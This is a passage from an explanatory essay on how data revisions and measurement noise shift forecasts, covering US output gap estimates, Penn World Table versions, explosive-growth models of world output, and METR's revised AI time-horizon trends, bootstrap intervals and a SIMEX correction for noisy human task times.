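When a forecast changes, corrections to old data may be only part of the cause. New observations also change the fitted trend, even if nobody touches the old ones. Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, measured the two effects separately for the US output gap, which is the percentage difference between actual output and its trend. They estimated the gap for each quarter from 1966 to 1997 in three ways:

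- The real-time estimate fits the trend to the vintage available in that quarter.
- The quasi-real estimate uses the vintage of early 2000 but drops all observations after that quarter.
- The final estimate uses the whole of the 2000 vintage.

The real-time and quasi-real estimates cover the same dates, so any difference between them comes from data revisions. The quasi-real and final estimates use the same revised data, so any difference between them comes from re-estimating the trend with later observations.

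Orphanides and van Norden compared eight methods of fitting the trend. The table shows four of them, with typical (root-mean-square) changes as a percentage of output. The last column shows the share of quarters in which the real-time and final gaps had opposite signs. The Hodrick–Prescott filter is a smoothing method whose trend bends gradually.

| Trend | Data revision | Re-estimation | Total change | Wrong sign |
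|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.44 | 4.34 | 5.12 | 49% |
| Line with a break in 1973 | 1.10 | 1.51 | 1.78 | 22% |
| Quadratic curve | 1.06 | 2.63 | 2.91 | 35% |
| Hodrick–Prescott filter | 0.66 | 1.60 | 1.83 | 41% |

For every trend in the table, re-estimation changed the gap more than data revision did. The effect was largest for the straight-line trend because US growth slowed after 1973. A line fitted to the fast earlier years ran too high, so in real time the economy appeared to be 3.5% below trend on average, when with hindsight it was 1.3% above. In the 1975 recession the real-time gap was deeply negative, but the final estimate for the same quarters was around zero.

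Allowing for the break removed most of the re-estimation error, and data revision then made up a larger share of the remaining error. The method relies partly on hindsight, since the researchers chose 1973 as the date of the break. However, they included the break in the real-time trend only from 1977, when economists were already debating the slowdown.

Two of the eight models also used inflation to estimate the output gap, but the extra coefficients were hard to estimate and the resulting gaps were no more reliable. One of these models had a typical revision of 4.0 points, three times the standard error that the model gave for it. In a follow-up paper, *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, Orphanides and van Norden found that many gaps that seem to predict inflation in hindsight do much worse when estimated in real time.

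An AI forecaster can separate the two effects with the same three fits, but only if someone has kept the old data files. The American results suggest that cleaner data would leave most of the uncertainty about the current trend. But the United States has good statistics, and revisions can matter much more where the data are poor.

### Growth rates that changed with the edition

The Penn World Table is a widely used dataset that converts countries' output to common international prices. *Is Newer Better?* (Johnson, Larson and colleagues, 2009) compared versions 6.1 and 6.2, released four years apart. Both versions use the same price survey, and the growth rates in their underlying national accounts have a correlation of 0.99. Yet Equatorial Guinea had the slowest growth of 40 African countries from 1975 to 1999 in version 6.1 and the second fastest in version 6.2.

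Across all countries, the average difference in growth was only about 0.1 percentage points a year, so the new version did not consistently raise or lower estimated growth. But the differences varied widely between countries. For average growth over 29 years, they had a standard deviation of 1.08 percentage points, while growth averaged about 1.5%. Adding one standard deviation to 1.5% growth gives about 2.6%, which cuts the time for income per person to double from 47 years to 27.

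The standard deviation was 5.39 points for growth in single years. Averaging over 29 years reduced it to 1.08 points, a factor of five, which is close to the factor of 5.4 (the square root of 29) expected if yearly errors were independent. These errors partly cancel in the average growth rate, but they add up in the level. An error of 1.08 points a year for 29 years makes the starting level wrong by about 30%.

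The levels go wrong in this way because the table's compilers estimate each country's output directly for only one benchmark year, 1996 in these versions, for which they have detailed prices. They reach the other years by applying growth rates step by step, so each step away from 1996 can add an error. Johnson and colleagues found that revisions to output levels grew with distance from 1996. Revisions were also larger for small economies and for countries whose data the compilers had graded as poor. Changes in growth rates came mainly from how the compilers processed the national accounts, such as by splicing several sources into a long series, rather than from revisions by the countries.

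Johnson and colleagues reran 13 well-known studies of economic growth with version 6.2. Nine gave the same or nearly the same results. Of the four that changed, one had found that countries with volatile economies grew more slowly, but this result was no longer statistically significant. Another had identified periods when a country's growth accelerated and stayed high. Of the 100 such periods found with either version, only 65 appear in both. Studies that used yearly data were less robust than those that used long averages, which is a reason to use a long base period when yearly figures are unreliable.

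### Ancient output and explosive growth

Some forecasters argue from a much longer record that AI could make the world economy grow explosively. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, argued that more people produce more ideas and that better technology then supports more people. For most of history, the model predicts, population grows at a rate proportional to its size. In Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the same idea applies to gross world product, the output of the whole world. Leaving out random shocks, the growth rate g depends on output y roughly as

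g = s × yᴮ

In this model, the growth rate of output, y, is proportional to yᴮ. Growth is exponential if B is zero, and the growth rate is proportional to output if B is one, as in Kremer's model of population. For any B above zero, y⁻ᴮ falls at a constant rate and reaches zero, making output infinite, after 1/(B × g) years, where g is the current growth rate. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC. With random shocks included, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% interval of 16 years either side.

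In a summary for the funder Open Philanthropy, Roodman reads the projection of infinite output as a sign that growth is unstable, not as a literal forecast, and names AI as the most plausible route to another explosion. The summary also describes a similar projection from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to population since AD 1 and, apparently in jest, predicted an infinite population on November 13, 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

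#### Where the early figures come from

Roodman's series starts with output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, an estimated 4 million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. Roodman concedes that calling such output "observed" stretches the truth.

The main datasets also share sources. DeLong (1998) used Kremer's population figures to estimate world output and, as Hanson (2000) describes, filled in early incomes by assuming a link between income and population growth. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reports that the economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 book by McEvedy and Jones for his estimates of the years before 1500. Kremer's figures draw on the same book. Agreement between the datasets is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

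Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued that the early estimates are too poor to support the theory. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also found little sign in archaeological data that growth had accelerated steadily before modern times. A single jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well, and gives less reason to expect another acceleration.

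Kremer's figures for world population are 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. The table changes only the AD 1 figure, to show how much can depend on one estimate.

| Population in AD 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC – AD 1 | Yearly growth, AD 1 – 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 231 million | 0.041% | 0.041% |
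| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

If the population in AD 1 was 36% higher than Kremer's figure, the acceleration in population growth disappears, and if it was 50% higher, growth slows instead. Even with Kremer's own figures, the growth rate does not rise steadily. Starting from his estimate of 50 million people in 1000 BC, the population grew by 0.12% a year over the next thousand years, then by 0.04% a year in the first millennium AD.

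#### The replies

In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, and that errors in the AD 1 population could easily exceed a factor of 1.5. He thought this removed only one piece of evidence. He argued that the better data since 1500 show continuous acceleration, and that a model of history as three separate exponential periods needs more adjustable numbers to fit those data.

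In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman also replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals one, although growth is explosive for any B above zero. But Roodman agreed that the data are very bad and that growth may have come in episodes, perhaps all of them in the past.

A rough calculation supports Roodman on the value of B. World output was $73.6 trillion in 2019, 46,000 times the figure for 10,000 BC. A curve fitted to only these two points, with output set to become infinite in 2047, has a B of 0.56. Doubling the ancient figure raises B to 0.60, and halving it lowers B to 0.53. A twofold error in the ancient figure changes B little because output has grown so much since then.

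But a single jump in the growth rate would also make B positive in a fit to the whole period. To tell a jump from a steady acceleration, a forecaster needs the figures in between, which Garfinkel distrusts. Forecasters also can't test those figures for news or noise, because no accurate later count will replace them.

Roodman's tests of his model are evidence against a smooth curve. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though he refitted the model to all earlier data each time. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. *Cold Takes' A note on historical economic growth*, which defends the accelerating pattern, calls the fit reasonable but ambiguous.

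The date of the explosion depends more on recent data than on ancient data. With B at 0.55 and no shocks, output would have to be growing about 6.5% a year in 2019 to become infinite in 2047. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate with the same B delays the explosion by 22 years, to about 2069.

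## What changed when AI capability data were revised

METR can test an AI system again on a better set of tasks as long as the company still offers it, whereas no one can recount the population of 10,000 BC. METR also publishes its original time horizons beside the current ones, so a forecaster can fit the same trend to both versions, as Orphanides and van Norden did with US output, and see how much the revision alone changes the forecast.

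### New tasks and new software

When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, leaving 102 as they were. It made most of the changes and removals to address confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or tasks that a system could pass without doing the work. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 systems and listed old and new values for seven.

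| System | Original horizon (minutes) | Revised horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision lowered the geometric mean of the seven horizons by only about 4%. But it made the trend steeper, because the horizons of both 2023 systems fell and those of all five 2025 systems rose.

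Mankiw and Shapiro's first regression, which tests whether initial figures predict their revisions, gives a slope of about +0.26 for these seven systems in logarithms. If the original horizons had contained random errors that the new tasks removed, the slope would be negative because the highest figures would tend to fall, but they rose. However, all seven revisions come from a single change of tasks, so they are closer to one observation than to seven.

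METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. If so, the revised horizon measures a slightly different quantity from the original, rather than the same one more accurately. METR still considers the new suite an improvement. With more long tasks, the upper end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 21 hours to 12. But among tasks of eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for six of 14 in the old suite and only five of 31 in the new one.

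The new estimates mostly lie within the old 95% intervals. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is an exception, with a new estimate of 3.6 minutes, below the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. This agreement is less reassuring than it appears, because METR calculates the intervals as if it had drawn an entirely new set of tasks, but nearly half of the new suite is identical to the old one.

Changing the software seems to have mattered less than changing the tasks. METR ran five systems on the old tasks with both programs. With Inspect, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, METR compared the programs using three systems and found differences of at most three minutes. Each comparison involved fresh attempts at the tasks, so luck probably explains part of the larger gaps.

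### How the revision tilted the line

METR's estimate of the doubling time for systems released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR calls this 20% more rapid progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means 26% faster growth, or 2.79 doublings a year instead of 2.21.

Most of that increase comes from the revisions to the two versions of GPT-4. They are the oldest points in the fit that starts in 2023, so they strongly affect its slope, and lowering their values adds about 0.35 doublings a year. Raising GPT-5's value adds about 0.09.

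In the fit from 2019, the mean release date falls in late 2023, so the GPT-4 points are close to the middle of the line. Lowering them adds less than 0.01 doublings a year to the slope. This is largely why the long trend's doubling time stayed at 196 days while both shorter trends steepened.

The next table shows the projected time from Opus 4.5's release in November 2025 until AI reaches 167-hour tasks. Each projection takes its starting level and growth rate from the same data vintage.

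| Base period starts in | Doubling time, original data | Doubling time, revised data | Wait, original data | Wait, revised data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 1,002 days | 976 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 846 days | 650 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 557 days | 440 days |

With the 2023 start date, the revision moves the crossing 196 days earlier, from March 2028 to September 2027. The higher horizon for Opus 4.5 accounts for only 24 of those days, and faster growth accounts for the rest. With the 2019 start date, the forecast moves by less than a month, almost entirely because of the higher Opus 4.5 horizon. For a threshold five doublings further away, the shift would be about a year with the 2023 trend and about three weeks with the 2019 trend. This revision had little effect on the 2019 trend because the largest changes happened to fall near the middle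 of its longer base period.

Corrections to old data changed METR's estimates more than new observations did, the reverse of the pattern for the US output gap. Adding Claude Opus 4.6 the following month shortened the doubling time since 2023 by only about eight days, although one system is limited evidence of how much new observations matter. METR's list of record-setting systems also shrank from 17 to 11 because METR did not retest the others, so some of the change in trend between vintages may reflect which systems remained.

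### Trends that mix vintages

The 196-day figure is only partly based on revised data, because it still uses the original horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The horizons of o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 are also only partly revised, because METR tested these models on the new tasks with the old software before OpenAI retired them.

The estimated time horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by about half on average. If those of the three older systems had also fallen by half, the doubling time since 2019 would be about 178 days instead of 196, and the trend would reach month-long tasks three months sooner. This probably overestimates the effect, because all 73 new tasks came from HCAST, a collection of longer software and research tasks, while METR measured GPT-2 on tasks that take a person a few seconds.

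A forecaster could convert the old figures using the seven systems with horizons in both vintages, but this is risky for figures so far outside the range of those seven. The line through the seven pairs would turn GPT-2's horizon of two seconds into about 0.3 seconds, which is shorter than any task in the suite. Dropping the three oldest systems avoids the problem but removes most of the base period.

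People can also mix data vintages when old numbers stay in circulation. METR's page of running results still uses GPT-5's original horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in an explanatory answer, although the January revision raised it to 3 hours and 34 minutes. In April, after a further correction, Lee put it at 3 hours. The increase from 3 hours to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours is two doublings in six months, or one every 91 days. Comparing the same 12 hours with GPT-5's original figure would give a doubling every 76 days.

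These changes also carry over to other organizations' datasets. The figures on Epoch AI's page *METR Time Horizons* come directly from METR, so a copy downloaded in December 2025 differs from one downloaded in February 2026.

Conversions between measures depend on the vintage too. Ho and colleagues matched their capability scores to METR's original horizons and obtained

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

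where C is a system's capability. On their scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. Between those two systems the time horizon grew 26-fold in METR's original data and 61-fold in the revised data. Ho and colleagues found that capability at the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year. Judging by these two systems alone, that pace corresponds to a doubling time of 4.9 months with the original horizons and 3.9 months with the revised ones. A forecaster who converts capability scores into horizons with the old equation therefore carries the old vintage into the result, even if every capability score is new.

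### The mistake in the curve fitting

METR's next revision corrected an error in its own calculations. For each system, METR looks for the horizon h and the steepness β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Its code had instead been maximizing

10 × (log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. The β² term is a regularization penalty, which keeps estimates from becoming extreme. Here it penalized steep curves, so every curve was shallower than the results supported.

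A curve that is too shallow overestimates the horizons of strong systems and underestimates those of weak ones. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong system's horizon, so its curve starts near 100% success and falls to 50% only near the longest tasks or beyond them. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task, which makes the estimated horizon too long. For a weak system, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so the curve stays near zero over most of the data and rises to 50% only towards the shortest tasks. Making that curve shallower moves the 50% point to a shorter task and makes the estimate too low. The mistake therefore raised the recent end of the trend and lowered the early end, which exaggerated growth.

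METR made the penalty negligible on March 3, 2026, eleven days after it published its first estimate for Opus 4.6. METR reports that the correction lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The estimate for Opus 4.6 became 11 hours and 59 minutes. If horizons double every 131 days, starting a forecast 20% lower delays the date it reaches any later horizon by 42 days, about a third of the doubling time.

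The same correction raised 80% horizons. The fitted curve reaches 80% success at

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Removing the penalty made the curves steeper, which moved the 50% and 80% horizons closer together. The 50% horizon is about 5.7 times as long as the 80% horizon when the slope, β, is 0.8, and four times as long when β is 1. For the newest systems, the 50% horizon fell while the 80% horizon rose. A forecaster could therefore have concluded that the correction made AI look worse or better, depending on which of METR's two series they used.

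Later figures suggest that the correction undid little of January's change in forecast dates. Metavert's October figures (about 294 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 129 days per doubling since 2023) give a forecast date for month-long tasks of 657 days after November 2025, only a week later than the January data did and more than six months earlier than the original data did. The October trend also includes newer systems, so the one-week difference does not isolate the effect of the correction. Opus 4.5's horizon returned almost to its original value, so an observer who followed only that model could have missed the lasting change in the trend.

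#### Revisions METR could still make

The corrected curve is one of several reasonable choices. METR tried alternatives that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, give less influence to single results, or drop the S-shape. For recent systems, these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A version in which every system's curve has the same steepness best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit.

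The choice of tasks can matter as much. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a company could in principle have trained a system on them. Excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, but changes most other systems' horizons by only 5–10%. The difference comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the results legitimate. Excluding the public tasks would still be defensible, and if horizons double every 131 days, it would make the dates projected from Opus 4.6 about 97 days later.

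### Longer and more open-ended tasks

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. Open-ended tasks test more of what AI research requires, but they also change what the series measures.

If systems are weaker at open-ended work than at coding, adding open-ended tasks to a coding-only suite lowers the newest systems' horizons. This could look like a slowdown even if every system improved on both kinds of task. The mix of tasks matters because results differ between them. On the evaluation-design tasks, METR rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but the models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

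Ratings like these show improvement, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time because nobody knows how far apart the two grades are. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends for work that is hard to check. A forecast that extends the time-horizon trend therefore still mainly describes progress on tasks with a clear test of success.

The longer tasks make time horizon estimates depend more on how human time relates to difficulty for AI. In October, Fithian recommended reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, particularly when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. Unlike a single horizon figure, the plots show how task difficulty for AI changes with human time. METR's November update has an appendix on such diagnostics and another on how METR estimates difficulty.

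To continue the older series, a forecaster needs systems that METR has measured on both task suites. If all their horizons changed by the same factor, a single adjustment could join the two series. In January's revision, the change differed between strong and weak systems, so a single adjustment could be misleading. A projection that starts at a new horizon but keeps the old growth rate has the same weakness.

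### When old scores in a capability index move

METR has to run a system again to revise that system's time horizon, unless only the curve fitting changes. A system's ECI score can change without a new run of that system, because ECI estimates system capabilities and benchmark difficulties jointly. A new result for one system can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and with it the estimated capability of every other system tested on that benchmark.

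Many systems' index scores are based on few benchmark results, so new results can shift them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, an average of just over seven benchmarks per system. They excluded systems with results on three or fewer benchmarks, so a single extra test can also bring an old system into the index for the first time.

New benchmarks are a likely source of revisions. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because few systems did well on them. When almost every score is near zero, a very hard benchmark and an extremely hard one fit the data about equally well. Later, better systems score in the middle of the range, which makes the estimate of difficulty more precise. If that estimate falls, earlier systems' capability scores that relied heavily on the benchmark should fall too.

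Revisions also spread between models because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is fixed at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, so a change in the estimated gap between those two alters other models' scores instead. Ho and colleagues estimate capabilities of 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.51 for o3 and 2.65 for GPT-5. Scaling the 0.84-unit gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to 20 points gives o3 a score of 146.7. If new results raised GPT-5's capability by 0.1 and changed nothing else, GPT-5 would stay at 150 and o3 would fall to 144.9. At about five points per doubling of the time horizon, o3 would lose about a third of a doubling.

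Published before-and-after scores for a single old system are hard to find, so it is uncertain how large such changes are in practice. Ho and colleagues varied the minimum number of benchmarks per system and got very similar results. This is some evidence that the overall trend is stable, but it does not rule out large changes for individual systems. A forecaster who updates an ECI trend should download the whole table again, because adding the latest score to an old copy mixes scores from two different fits.

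#### Successive estimates from Anthropic's index

The best-documented change in a capability index is to its growth rate. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up in its version of the ECI at 1.5 times or more. The report on Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times, and METR's November study, about six weeks after the first estimate, put it at 1.9. If the earlier pace was 15.5 points a year, as in Anthropic's fit from the spring, a further 50 points would take 26 months at a speed-up of 1.5 times, 23 months at 1.7 and 20 months at 1.9.

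The last rise in the speed-up estimate came from adding unreleased models. The three 2026 models listed by The Indian Express are new observations, while the 2022 model is closer to a revision because it changes the record of a period that already had data. None of this shows that earlier scores were wrong. The three speed-up estimates also share most of their data, so their steady rise is not three separate pieces of evidence for acceleration.

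Forecasters responded strongly. Paul Christiano and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, both published new timelines after METR's study. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agreed with the direction of the changes but asked whether people should be so sensitive to the exact set of points on Anthropic's graph. thezvi thinks the companies' statements about their own progress should already have moved these forecasts. If so, only part of the change reflects the new data, and part reflects forecasters having responded too slowly before.

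### Whether revisions push forecasts the same way

METR's January revision made growth since 2023 look faster, and its March correction by itself should have made it look slower. The January change was much larger, so the combined effect mostly reflects one revision and is little help in predicting the next. The seven revised horizons can't substitute for a longer history of revisions, because they all depend on the same new tasks.

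If each revision were equally likely to bring a forecast forward or push it back, three revisions would all move it in the same direction a quarter of the time. It would take six revisions for that chance to fall below 5%. Two revisions with opposite effects also don't show that revisions are balanced, because this would happen about a third of the time even if four out of five revisions brought forecasts forward.

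Possible future corrections would also move forecast dates in both directions. Most of the alternative curves METR tried would lower the newest 50% horizons more than the older ones, which would slow the measured trend and delay its crossing dates. METR expects that correcting for noise in human task times would have a similar effect. But ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise horizons by 28–47%. If the growth rate stayed the same, this would bring every crossing forward by between a third and just over half of a doubling time.

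The record is too short to estimate an average bias well enough to subtract it from a forecast in advance. But the January revision gives an idea of how large an error can be. It moved a forecast of less than two and a half years by more than six months, even though the last system in the data, the threshold and the start of the base period stayed the same.

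## Simulating errors in the underlying measurements

Two revisions are too few to show how wrong METR's current figures might be. Researchers can learn more by altering the data to mimic a real error, refitting the trend, and seeing how far the forecast moves.

### Ten thousand altered datasets

Kwa and colleagues tested their forecast for month-long tasks this way. For each source of uncertainty, they made 10,000 random changes to the data and recalculated the crossing date each time.

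| Source of uncertainty | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Drew a new set from the existing tasks |
| Attempts | Drew a new set from each system's attempts |
| AI systems | Drew a new set of systems to fit the line through |
| Analysis choices | Varied the weight of similar tasks and the regularization penalty |
| Human times | Multiplied each task's length by a random factor |

Each new set was drawn with replacement, so it repeats some items and omits others. With 12 frontier systems, about 35% of the new sets lack GPT-2, the oldest system and the one with the most influence on the slope. The random factors for human times were based on the spread in the times people actually took.

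The resulting 80% interval for month-long tasks is about two years wide, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, although the paper's introduction gives the end as mid-2031. Kwa and colleagues say the interval is fairly narrow because their data make it unlikely that growth is much slower than one doubling every eight months. They say most of their uncertainty comes instead from possible future changes to the trend and from whether results on these tasks carry over to real work. Fitting only the data from 2024 and 2025 moves the central date by more than the width of the interval.

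Other forecasts use the same technique but vary fewer inputs. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, resamples AI systems 10,000 times to get ranges for when horizons will reach a workday, a week, a month and a year of human work. The paper acknowledges that it keeps METR's tasks fixed, so its ranges could be narrower than METR's even if its forecast is no more certain. It also follows METR in leaving out systems with measured horizons above 16 hours. This could bias the slope downwards, because a system with a true horizon of 15 hours stays in the data if its measurement is too low but may drop out if its measurement is too high.

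### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

METR's published intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws the data at three levels:

1. Draw task families with replacement until there are as many as in the suite. A family is a group of similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each task drawn, draw from the system's attempts in the same way.
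4. Refit the curve and record the time horizon.

After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The levels matter because repeated attempts at one task provide little new information. Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's attempts at a given task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide less information about a system than one attempt at each of eight tasks, and a bootstrap that redrew only attempts would produce intervals far too narrow.

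The enlarged suite has 79 families, and each is missing from about 37% of the redraws. Some redraws therefore contain very few of the long tasks that a strong system fails. In those redraws, the fitted curve reaches 50% well beyond the length of the longest task. This helps explain why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours, although no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours.

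For the trend from 2019 to 2025, the bootstrap gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. A projection from o3's horizon of 110 minutes reaches month-long tasks about 16 months earlier at the low end of that interval than at the high end.

A bootstrap can only reuse the tasks in the suite, so no resample will contain a 100-hour task or a type of work that the suite lacks. METR's version also treats the recorded human time for each task as exact. In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry judged the selection of tasks to be the largest source of uncertainty in time horizons, often a factor of two in either direction. But Barry was least sure about the effect of errors in human times, which METR's intervals omit.

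### Estimating a horizon without the noise

Adding random errors to human times shows how much a forecast varies, but not whether errors already in the data have biased it, as they probably have for the strongest systems. Suppose a suite has 30 tasks that truly take four hours and five that truly take 16, and METR mistakenly records three of the four-hour tasks as taking 16. A system that completes every four-hour task and no 16-hour task will appear to succeed at three of the eight tasks recorded as 16 hours. Its fitted success curve will fall too slowly as tasks get longer, and its estimated 50% horizon will be too long. Mistakes in the other direction are rarer because there are fewer long tasks to mislabel.

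The same mistakes lower the 80% horizon, as the regularization penalty did, because a two-parameter curve cannot fit the top and bottom separately (METR, 2026).

SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", estimates what a result would have been without measurement noise:

1. Estimate the variance of the noise already in the data, σ².
2. Add artificial noise with variance λσ², for several positive values of λ, and refit the model many times at each level.
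3. Fit a curve that relates the average result to λ.
4. Extend the curve back to λ = −1, where the total noise variance, (1 + λ)σ², would be zero.

Suppose that in a simple regression, y rises by 2 for each unit of x, and x has a variance of 4 but its recorded values also contain noise with a variance of 1. The noise flattens the fitted line, so its slope is 2 × 4/5, or 1.60. Adding more noise with a variance of 1 lowers the slope to 1.33, and adding noise with a variance of 2 instead lowers it to 1.14. A researcher who knows only these three slopes and the original noise variance can extrapolate back to zero noise. A straight line through the first two slopes gives 1.87, an exponential curve through them 1.92, and a quadratic through all three 1.94. Each estimate is closer to the true slope of 2 than the original 1.60, but the result depends on the curve chosen.

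#### The correction for Claude Opus 4.6

Barry first estimated how noisy METR's human times are. Barry measured the spread between attempts using tasks that several people had completed, and the accuracy of estimates using tasks that had both an earlier estimate and measured times. About 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of 3 of the true length, and about 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. In natural logarithms, the standard deviations were 0.78 for an attempt and 1.05 for an estimate.

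Averaging n attempts divides the variance by n. A task that four people completed therefore has a typical error of a factor of 1.5, compared with 2.9 for an estimated task. Most of the longest tasks have only estimates, so the noise is greatest on the tasks that most affect the newest systems' results. Barry assumed no noise for tasks under a minute, which METR had timed differently.

For each value of λ, Barry created 200 noisy datasets, refitted the horizons, and then fitted

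horizon with added noise / observed horizon = e^(βλ)

At λ = −1, this multiplies the observed horizon by e^(−β). The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. That implies a β of about 0.45, so adding the same amount of noise again would lengthen the horizon by about 57% on average.

Results varied widely around the average. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contained, the middle 95% of results ranged from no change to a 150% increase. Barry could not rule out any true reduction from 0% to 60%. The correction also depends on the assumed noise level. If the true noise variance were half of Barry's estimate, the curve would reach zero noise at λ = −0.5, and the horizon would fall by only 20%.

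Barry repeated the correction with other shapes for the success curve. The uncorrected figures in the table are calculated from the percentage changes Barry reported.

| Success curve | Horizon before correction | Horizon after correction |
|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Logistic, same steepness for all systems | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
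| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |

The four curves give horizons that differ by several hours before the correction and by about one hour after it. Much of the difference between reasonable curves may therefore come from how sensitive each is to noise in the task lengths. All four corrections assume the same noise level, so their agreement is not evidence that the level is right. METR's logistic curve, applied to private tasks alone, gives a corrected horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, barely above the lower end of METR's published interval.

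A cruder check had a smaller effect. Barry suspected that several of the longest tasks take at least eight hours but less time than METR had recorded, and so capped all task lengths at eight hours. This reduced recent 50% horizons by 10–15%, and some remained above eight hours. Large overestimates of a few task lengths are therefore not the main reason the newest horizons are long.

### What correcting only the newest systems does to the slope

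Barry found that noise in human times had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of systems before Claude Opus 4.5. The correction therefore changes the slope of the trend line, and the size of the change depends on the base period.

The next table applies the 36% reduction to Opus 4.6 alone. The first row uses METR's doubling time of about 123 days for systems since 2023. The second uses a line through six record-setting systems, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. One of the six is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose horizon is taken as about six hours because Lee describes the estimate for Opus 4.6 as twice as long. Each projection starts from the horizon of Opus 4.6.

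| Base period starts in | Doubling time, before → after | Month-long tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 123 → 127 days | May 2027 → August 2027 |
| 2025 | 113 → 129 days | April 2027 → August 2027 |

With the 2023 start, the delay is 96 days, and almost all of it comes from the lower starting level. With the 2025 start, the change in slope also matters, and the delay is 142 days. For a threshold five doublings further away, the delay is about 115 days with the 2023 start and about 220 days with the 2025 start.

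Before the correction, growth since 2025 looks about 9% faster than growth since 2023, and afterwards the difference disappears. That doesn't prove that growth has been steady, because the correction could be anywhere in Barry's range. With a 60% reduction, the doubling time since 2025 would be 150 days, and with no reduction it would remain 113. Errors in measuring one system could therefore make a forecaster's doubling time a third longer if they use the short base period. The same 60% reduction lengthens the doubling time since 2023 by only about eight days.

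### Carrying errors in human times through to the trend

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026 carried the uncertainty in human completion times through every stage of METR's calculation, from tasks to horizons to the trend. It allowed for failed attempts, for times based on only a few people, and for tasks whose lengths METR had estimated because nobody had completed them.

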